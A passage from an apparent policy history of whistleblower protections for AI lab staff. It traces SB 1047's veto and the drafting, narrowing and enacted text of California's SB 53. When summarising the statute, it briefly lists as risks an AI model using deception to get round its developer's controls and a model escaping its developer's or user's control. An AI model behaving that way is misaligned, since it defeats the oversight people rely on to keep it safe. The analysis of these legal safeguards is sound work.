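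**Security.** In written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, Altman claimed that OpenAI had "strict internal security controls". Saunders and Kokotajlo responded by citing a major breach, with a link to a July 2024 New York Times report, and a "series of other internal security concerns", for which they gave no source. Saunders described one such concern that September in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024). He stated that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He was under oath and in a position to know, but he gave no dates or documents that would let an outsider check his account.

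In their letter, the former employees wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices", and linked to a Business Insider article about Leopold Aschenbrenner's interview. Their only evidence was Aschenbrenner's own account, which differs from OpenAI's stated reason for firing him.

They noted that prominent safety researchers, including co-founders, had left. They also quoted Jan Leike, who had led the team working on control of superhuman AI and who posted when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders, who had reported to Leike, testified that the team's leaders and many of its researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

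OpenAI's reply addressed the charge of bad faith but not the incidents. *Disappointed but not surprised*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, gives the company's statement in garbled form, but the substance is clear enough. A spokesperson strongly disagreed with how the two men had described OpenAI's position on the bill, pointed to the federal bills it had endorsed, and repeated that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government because of national security and competitiveness.

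SB 1047 would not have covered any of the incidents, because GPT-4 was too small to be a covered model. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not claim that the bill applied. They argued that the incidents had caused no catastrophe only because truly dangerous systems did not yet exist, and that the companies' safety processes could not have handled such systems. They listed the incidents as evidence of OpenAI's habits and as a reason not to rely on those habits later.

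### The employees' statement of September 2024

On 9 September, the day the bill went to Newsom, a much larger group of insiders publicly backed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113.

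The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, and they called the bill a "meaningful step forward". In these passages they argued for testing and safeguards, while Axios drew attention to the protections for employees in its own summary of the bill.

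The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google; Leike, who by then had moved to Anthropic; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI; Saunders; and Kokotajlo.

Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of the 113 signatories still worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. In June, all four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* withheld their names. Tech.co mentions the anonymous signatories of the September statement separately from the 37, which suggests that most or all of the 15 from OpenAI signed openly. Endorsing a bill probably felt safer than accusing an employer, and OpenAI's retreat over exit agreements may also have encouraged them.

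The 37 signatures show that some people with inside knowledge disagreed with the position their employers were lobbying for. The signers were a small, self-selected part of very large workforces, so their views are not evidence of what most staff thought. If a company had punished any of them for signing, SB 1047's whistleblower clause would not have protected them, because it did not cover public support for legislation.

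### The Senate hearing

On 17 September, a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee held a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Saunders, Toner, Harris and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI researcher who had become chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee among them, since Toner had been a board member. The senators were considering federal legislation, and Saunders did not mention SB 1047 in his written testimony, although the bill was then awaiting Newsom's decision.

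He attached the full text of *A Right to Warn* and asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for whistleblowers. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked him to expand, he said it was very unclear which parts of government had expertise in which problems. He then asked that protections extend beyond suspected violations of law to suspected "harm or risk imposed on society". This was broader than SB 1047, which protected reports of dangers that broke no law only when the risk reached the level of critical harm.

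Mitchell described the position of an employee still deciding whether to report. She had tried to work out when whistleblowing was justified and when it would breach a confidentiality agreement, and had found nobody to ask. She said such an employee is alone against a rich company with lawyers ready to punish the smallest mistake, and is likely to lose the income that would pay for a lawyer. She suggested an agency that people could phone with hypothetical questions, and whistleblowing training for new staff. SB 1047's notices to employees would have partly met the second suggestion, but neither the bill nor section 1102.5 provided for anything like the agency.

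Toner explained what the gap described in the June letter means in practice. A potential whistleblower, she said, has to guess whether a concern is financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to protect them. The need for protection therefore "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) asked for clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover, and for rules requiring developers to disclose their testing, risk management and incidents. Blumenthal told her that the gap in the law was a very important point.

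At the hearing, Toner also described a real case similar to Jacob Hilton's hypothetical example of a testing team that runs out of time. She said OpenAI had launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and that people inside the company had since raised concerns that it had been unable to fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner had left the board before the launch and was relying on others' reports. Saunders said OpenAI often agreed on release dates with customers before deciding how much safety work to do.

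Harris did not address whistleblowers directly, but he had helped draft two Californian bills on election deepfakes and said that industry lobbyists weakened such legislation by asking legislators at a late stage to change "shall" to "may", which made duties optional. He also told Blumenthal that California's agencies were far smaller than federal ones and that the state's budget deficit made any costly law hard to pass. These constraints give some support to Kwon's doubts about what a state could do, although Harris cited them as a reason for Congress to act, not as an argument against state laws.

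### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to work at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies.

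Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI wanted, but he sided with the former employees on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, answering "I disagree" to those who said that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. If Congress did not act, he thought, a California-only approach might well be warranted. He shared OpenAI's concern about innovation but did not predict that companies would leave the state.

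Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that the governor's office had raised none of these criticisms while the bill could still be amended. The two objections are less contradictory than Wiener suggested, since a law based on how people use AI could cover more small models and fewer harmless uses of large ones. The sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), included Wiener's statement. It also offered journalists interviews with the former OpenAI employees Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu, so by then the sponsors were organising part of the former employees' public role.

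Newsom did not mention the whistleblower clause, employees, contractors or confidentiality agreements. His summary of the bill covered only its safety requirements and the Board of Frontier Models. A California governor can strike out individual items only where they spend money, so he could not keep the clause while rejecting the rest of the bill. His objection to the size threshold was, if anything, a reason to widen the clause, which did not protect staff at companies that built only smaller models. His other objections concerned the safety standards imposed on companies and had little bearing on whether an employee could safely warn the Attorney General. Wiener said he would take up the subject again in the next legislative session, working with the AI safety group that the governor was convening.

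## How SB 53 was drafted and narrowed in 2025

Scott Wiener introduced a new AI safety bill on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The first text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), was a single sentence saying that the Legislature intended to establish safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the findings of an expert group Newsom had set up after the veto. It imposed no duties on companies and did not mention whistleblowers. Over the next nine months, legislators turned this placeholder into a whistleblower bill, added transparency duties, and then cut back both.

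### A bill about whistleblowers

Wiener replaced the sentence with a full text on 27 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and bills, preserves the version from early March. That version had two parts, a whistleblower clause and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both came from SB 1047, and Newsom had not criticised either in his veto message.

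The clause applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a single foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It barred them from silencing or punishing employees who reported a "critical risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, a model that acted with little human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, or a model that escaped its developer's or user's control. Employees could also report that a company had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks.

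SB 1047's whistleblower clause covered employees who reported a company for neglecting the bill's long list of safety duties. The March text of SB 53 had no such duties, so it relied entirely on the former OpenAI employees' argument, made since June 2024, that staff should be able to report a grave danger whether or not anyone had broken a law.

SB 53 also changed who could receive protected reports, from the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner under SB 1047 to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and any colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. In court, an employee would have to show that the report had contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief would have to consider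 whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up.

The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode under the name Encode Justice. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 8 April, quotes the sponsors' case. They argued that engineers would probably be the first to know that a product was dangerous, but that company contracts often forbade nearly every disclosure the law did not expressly protect. Like the signatories of *A Right to Warn*, they pointed out that existing law protects reports of violations, which helps little in "a nearly unregulated industry". They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, and that the bill would make an emerging industry norm compulsory.

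The committee's staff agreed, writing that insiders were "uniquely positioned" to identify problems because most government bodies could not evaluate these models without inside information. In 2024, Jason Kwon had cited the state's lack of expertise as a reason to keep it out of AI safety. The committee instead saw it as a reason to protect people who could supply that expertise.

The committee received no timely opposition and passed the bill 13 to 0. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. Companies and trade groups later objected to the whistleblower clause. They may have had little reason to spend effort opposing the bill in the spring, when it imposed few duties and might still change.

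### The working group's report and the July expansion

Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report on 17 June. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The report did not endorse any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose their safety practices and others could check them. To show why disclosure mattered, the report cited tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused lung cancer and had concealed it.

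The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a later hearing, includes the passage on whistleblowers. The group had found that most whistleblower laws focus on violations of law, while some conduct may "clearly pose a risk and violate company policies" without breaking any law. Its example was a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which is very close to the case Jacob Hilton described in 2024. The group suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports on a broader range of activities and pointed to the "good faith" reporting standards used in cybersecurity.

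According to the San Francisco Public Press, the group also recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". The newspaper may have made the advice sound firmer than it was, since the group's language about reportable conduct was tentative. Still, on both points, the governor's chosen expert panel clearly favoured wider protection than California's general law offered, largely for the same reasons as the former employees.

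Wiener then announced that he was expanding the bill "into a broader effort to boost transparency", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The amendments of 8 and 17 July required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report publicly on the risks of each new model, and tell the Attorney General about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Independent auditors would check compliance from 2030, and the maximum penalty was $10 million. The Assembly privacy committee approved this version unanimously on 16 July.

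The new duties gave the whistleblower clause more to work with, because an employee who saw a company ignore its published framework could now report a violation of law. The drafters also widened the clause itself in three ways between April and early September:

- **Contracts.** The spring text forbade any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a protected report. By 2 September the ban also covered contracts, and it applied to signing them as well as enforcing them.
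- **Managers.** Employees could now report to any person with authority over them, and not only to a colleague with power to investigate.
- **Scale of harm.** The threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The addition of contracts matters most for the history of the campaign. OpenAI had used contracts to silence departing staff, and a company could have argued that an individual exit agreement was not a "rule, regulation, or policy". The new wording, which the California Legislature kept in the enacted bill, closed off that argument for reports to the authorities but did not restore anyone's freedom to criticise a company in public.

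### The rewriting of late August and early September

Legislators narrowed SB 53 in two rounds, a week apart. On 20 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its "suspense file", a list of expensive bills that the committee holds so it can decide on many of them in one sitting. The committee released the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the Assembly adopted those amendments on 2 September. The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 5 September.

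The table compares the July bill with the resulting text. Two floor analyses, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), cover the later changes. The first describes the text of 2 September and the second lists all the recent amendments, so comparing them shows when most of the changes came.

| Subject | July text | Final text | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | The whistleblower clause covered them | The clause does not cover them | 5 September |
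| Employees who may report a catastrophic risk | All employees | Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | 5 September |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None | 29 August |
| Annual revenue that triggers the heavier duties | More than $100 million | More than $500 million | 29 August |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation | 5 September |
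| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | 5 September |
| Updating which companies the law covers | The Attorney General could issue regulations | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature | 5 September |

Once the audits were gone, enforcement depended on incident reports and whistleblowers, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out in the week between the two rounds. A company that broke its own safety rules would rarely be caught unless "someone inside" spoke up. Within days, the Assembly greatly reduced the number of insiders the law would protect. Each change might have been defensible by itself, but together they removed the audits and weakened the whistleblower protections that enforcement now relied on more heavily.

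Several smaller amendments also helped the companies. Some kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they had caused harm. For example, a company had to report the theft of a model's weights only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. A company could defend a misleading statement about risk by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The drafters excluded lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk and barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

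The final rewrite also added some duties. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold would have to publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents and comply with the whistleblower clause.

Because the changes were so large, Assembly rules sent the bill back to the privacy committee for a hearing on 11 September. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, told members that the last amendments would "more closely align with the working group's recommendations", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). That was true of the new duties for smaller developers but not of the other main changes. The committee's staff wrote that the audit requirement had matched the group's emphasis on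 independent evaluation, and the working group had specifically cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Removing contractors also went against the group's advice as the Public Press reported it.

The committee passed the bill 12 to 1, the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29 to 8 the next day. The bill had lost the unanimous support it had in the spring, even though legislators had just removed several of its most demanding provisions. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

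### How one phrase came to exclude employees

SB 1047 and SB 53 both used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used it to define which contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers would have the same protection as staff.

The March 2025 text of SB 53 repeated this language so closely that it used "critical harm" and "covered models", two terms that SB 1047 had defined and the new bill had not. This is strong evidence that the drafters copied the definition from the vetoed bill. The definition still widened the clause. Anyone who performed services for wages under a contract of employment already qualified, so only outsiders had to work on risk to be covered.

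On 5 September the drafters removed outsiders from the bill's coverage and applied the test to employees, defining a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The earlier text had required advisers only to be "involved with" such work, whereas "responsible for" suggests an assigned duty.

A software engineer in a product group might learn that the company has skipped a dangerous-capability test to meet a launch date. Under the March text, the engineer could have reported any critical risk that followed, but the September text would first require the engineer to show that the job included responsibility for this kind of risk. An outside specialist hired to run the test would have had a claim to protection under the March definition but has none under the new clause. The privacy committee's staff acknowledged that "red-teamers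 or auditors" would not be protected. Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to see a danger first.

### The arguments over the clause

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, whose members include many large technology companies, wrote a joint letter opposing the bill unless legislators amended it further. They welcomed the September changes but still objected to the whistleblower clause. They argued that California already had robust protections that covered AI companies, and that a special standard for one industry would cause confusion. Existing law, they said, protects reports of illegal acts, so employers and employees know which reports are covered.

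This argument did not address the problem that the clause was meant to solve. If protection depends on illegality and most dangerous conduct in AI development is legal, existing law leaves most warnings unprotected. The letter cited two laws that went further, but neither fills the gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects people who report unsafe working conditions, which do not include the danger that a model could help someone build a weapon. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals mainly with fraud against shareholders, so employees are still left with the guesswork that Helen Toner had described to the Senate in 2024.

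The trade groups had a stronger objection about vagueness. The clause covered only a "specific and substantial" danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, and they complained of the "inherently subjective nature of these terms". Frontier researchers often disagree about what is risky, so two competent people could reach opposite conclusions about whether the clause covered the same test result. The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, had argued that an earlier version's definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators" and could expose responsible developers to investigation over hypothetical scenarios.

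But courts regularly apply such standards. New York's general whistleblower statute uses almost the same words for every industry, and the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards that break no law. Vague terms also create risk for employees, who may not know in advance whether a report qualifies. A trade group worried about uncertainty could have asked for clearer definitions. The September amendments instead dealt with the problem mostly by reducing the number of people who could make a report.

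Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told the Public Press why the sponsors accepted narrower protections. He said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if the law protected too many people, "the number of them that might take advantage of this in an unfair way" would become very high. Encode wanted to protect the public, but it also took seriously the companies' wish to guard trade secrets and not to be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

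The trade-secret argument had the same weakness as in 2024, because the clause did not protect leaks to newspapers or competitors. The bill also exempted whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. Gandhi's concern about the number of reports was more substantial, since every complaint can take up a company's time and lead to legal fees even if it stays confidential. Nobody in the published debate offered evidence about how often employees misuse comparable protections in other industries, so legislators had little basis for judging how large that burden would be.

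Two organisations that had supported an early draft covering more people criticised the narrower version. Margaux Ewen, who directs the whistleblower protection programme at the nonprofit The Signals Network, wrote to the Public Press that the narrowing threatened "transparency and accountability in a booming industry" with little regulation. She argued that the broadest definition of a whistleblower best protects both the public and the whistleblower. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, had wanted the protections to be "fairly broad and fairly standard" and complained that the final text covered "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". The committee still listed both organisations as supporters on 11 September, although staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

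Rosenberg also said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. The Public Press reported that, except for a predicted catastrophe, the law protected employees only after someone had been hurt. These criticisms were overstated. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, helps to determine which employees the clause covers. The clause protects those employees when they report a danger or a breach of the act, and they need only reasonable cause for their belief, not certainty. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether protection applied before harm occurred, he answered hesitantly, "I think it would be before or after."

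Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter that the committee quoted, the company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's benefits, including protection for reports of substantial dangers arising from catastrophic risk.

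In 2024 Anthropic criticised SB 1047's whistleblower clause. It asked for the bill to exclude contractors from the protections, cover only reports of false statements and protocol breaches, and allow 15 days for reporting incidents, but the final version did none of these. SB 53 in its final form excluded contractors and allowed 15 days. It still protected some employees who reported dangers that broke no law, and Anthropic now publicly accepted that protection. Erik Mebust, Wiener's spokesman, told the Public Press that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" on the bill, but this does not establish that the company asked again for contractors to be excluded.

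The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Google or Meta. When Assembly member Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. According to Transformer, the companies made most of their complaints in his office, arguing that the bill would force them to file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and deal with differing state laws.

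### Who asked for the September changes

The public record shows who took part in the negotiations but not who proposed each change. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the [Newsom] administration". Billen attributed the last amendments to negotiations with the administration and with stakeholders who had raised "good faith concerns about large developers". The committee's staff wrote that the drafters had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Mebust confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet before the vote, and Politico had reported in July that Wiener had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions.

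Soon after the bill passed, Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the end-of-session negotiations. When the newspaper asked his office for the names of the people and organisations involved, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". The Legislature does not publish records of who changes a bill. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections. It disclosed no communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows the Legislature to withhold such records but does not require it to.

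Judging by Gandhi's account, company pressure probably influenced the narrowing of the clause. The administration may have wanted it too, because Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. No published document shows that a particular company, trade association or official asked for the words "covered employee". David Evan Harris, the former Meta employee, had warned the Senate about late rewriting in 2024. The events of September 2025 fit his warning, but it is not evidence of who was responsible.

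### What former lab employees did

There is far less evidence of former employees' involvement in SB 53 than in SB 1047. In 2024 they wrote to the governor, testified before the US Senate and joined more than a hundred current and former staff in a public statement, and SB 1047's sponsors offered journalists interviews with them.

The best-documented contribution in 2025 came from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. He was responding to an 11 August letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane asked the governor to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code required companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full, so Lehane's proposal could have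 removed much of the public disclosure that SB 53 was meant to secure. It could also have weakened the whistleblower clause, because employees would have struggled to report a breach of the act by a company the state had already deemed compliant.

In the first week of September, Transformer quoted an X post in which Brundage called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as a champion of harmonised rules when it had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". A current OpenAI employee, whom Transformer did not name, wrote in a private post of being troubled by the company's recent public statements and "concerned that Miles is concerned". Saunders and Kokotajlo had made a similar argument a year earlier, when they accused the company of supporting regulation only in the abstract. Brundage's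 quoted post criticised OpenAI's lobbying but did not discuss whistleblowers or propose wording for the bill.

The final text let the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that could stand in for SB 53's incident-reporting rules if they were at least as strict. This partly resembles Lehane's request, but it does not cover the European code, and a voluntary agreement with a federal agency might not qualify. Neither the letter nor the legislative analyses show whether his request led to the provision.

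Daniel Kokotajlo's connection with the bill was indirect. The committee analysis of 11 September lists the AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation he leads, among the supporters of SB 53. A footnote in the analysis about when AI might match human abilities cites his *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published that April. The listing does not show whether Kokotajlo testified or helped draft the bill, or what he thought of the September changes.

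The committee's lists of supporters do not include Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, Jacob Hilton or Lawrence Lessig, but the lists consist of organisations, and any of the three could have supported the bill elsewhere. No former lab employee spoke at the hearing on 11 September, where the chair allowed only two main witnesses from each side and Senator Scott Wiener brought representatives of two sponsors. After the bill passed, Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* urged Newsom to sign it and quoted eight supporters, including academics, entrepreneurs and nonprofit heads. It did not describe any of them as a former employee of a frontier AI company. One of the eight, Stuart Russell, had endorsed *A Right to Warn* in 2024.

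Several things may explain the difference. OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047, which gave its former staff a position to respond to, whereas most of the lobbying in 2025 took place in private. By June, the governor's own experts had argued much of the former employees' case, so insiders had less need to repeat it. Insiders also had very little time to respond to the rewritten clause, since the Assembly held its final vote only a week after the text of 5 September. When the Public Press examined the narrowed clause that December, it relied on what Saunders and Margaret Mitchell had told the Senate more than a year earlier to explain why AI employees needed protection.

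## What California's enacted whistleblower clause protects

Since 1 January 2026, two sets of rules have protected employees who report dangers at AI companies in California. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which protect a smaller group of "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The act's transparency duties also turned many safety promises into legal obligations, which gave all employees more violations to report under section 1102.5.

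Section 1107.1 of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), explicitly leaves section 1102.5 intact, including the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report breaches of SB 53. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found the purpose of this provision unclear and took it as a near-admission that many AI workers fall outside the new clause. Many do, but the provision also stops a company from arguing that the new clause replaced the older protection.

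The table compares the two sections, using the text on the legal reference site FindLaw. A covered employee who reports a violation can rely on both.

| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A violation of any statute, rule or regulation, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, lawful or not; a violation of SB 53's transparency duties |
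| Permitted recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency; a superior; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem; a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Required belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Banned means of silencing | Rules, regulations and policies | Rules, regulations, policies and contracts |
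| Trade secrets | Employers may still enforce confidentiality | No exception for employers |
| Other protected people | Suspected reporters, relatives of reporters, and employees who refuse to take part in a violation | None mentioned |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee | None in the section itself |

### The violations any employee can report

The law places its heaviest transparency duties on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its review of test results before a release, its protection of model weights against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version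 and its reasons within 30 days.

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

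An employee in any job who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has breached one of these duties can report it under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees can for the first time correct a company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities. The Institute also criticised SB 53 for leaving out relatives, a serious omission in the Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. That criticism applies only to the new clause, because section 1102.5, in FindLaw's copy, forbids retaliation against an employee for being related to someone who reported a violation.

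The general law has two weaknesses for AI staff. Its exception for trade secrets could leave a product engineer unprotected for sending the Attorney General unpublished test results. Companies also write their own frameworks, and a vague one gives employees little to report. Helen Toner asked the Senate how much testing is enough and who decides. SB 53 leaves both questions largely to the company.

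Employees may also have trouble finding out whether their employer is a frontier developer. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. In January 2026 the Institute listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so others may already have crossed the threshold.

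### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
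- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first item includes property, which its counterpart in the transparency part of the act omits, so staff who guard against thefts that would injure nobody may still be covered employees. The Institute says that a broad reading would cover anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one would cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. It thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide.

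Legislators directed courts to interpret the act liberally, which favours the broad reading. But the drafters deliberately replaced "all employees" with this phrase in September 2025, so a court is unlikely to extend it to nearly everyone, though a security engineer, for instance, has a good claim to protection.

The duty to notify employees of their rights may reduce the uncertainty about who is covered. Like SB 1047, SB 53 lets companies choose between workplace notices and a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who is covered before any dispute arises, and an employee who received it could use it as evidence of coverage.

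The clause protects covered employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. That means the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must create a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause harm above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The model could cause this harm in much the same ways as in the March draft: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

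According to the Institute, these conditions exclude an employee who foresees 49 deaths, hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a huge cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help. Such an employee is protected only if the company has also broken a law. A warning about weak containment, like the containment that failed in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, would count as a warning about escape from control, but the employee would still need reasonable grounds to expect harm on the required scale.

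Unlike the transparency duties, the employee clause covers risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold. The word "storage" also covers careless security, so an employee could warn that someone might steal a model that could help make a weapon.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objected to the federal exclusion, citing atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but caused deaths and lasting illness. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* noted that the Department of Defense had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the amendment. The federal exclusion removes protection only for reporting dangers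 from lawful federal activity, so employees on military projects are still protected if they report a breach of the company's transparency duties.

A separate provision, section 1107.2, excludes losses in the value of equity from the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. A scandal that cut a company's market value by billions would not be a catastrophic risk on that ground alone. The Public Press misread the provision as barring whistleblowers from suing over a fall in the company's shares. It does not affect what a dismissed employee can recover.

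### Whether protection begins before harm

A table in the Public Press article listed reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected" under SB 53. But the Institute reads the clause as covering reports of risk, and the statute's wording supports that reading.

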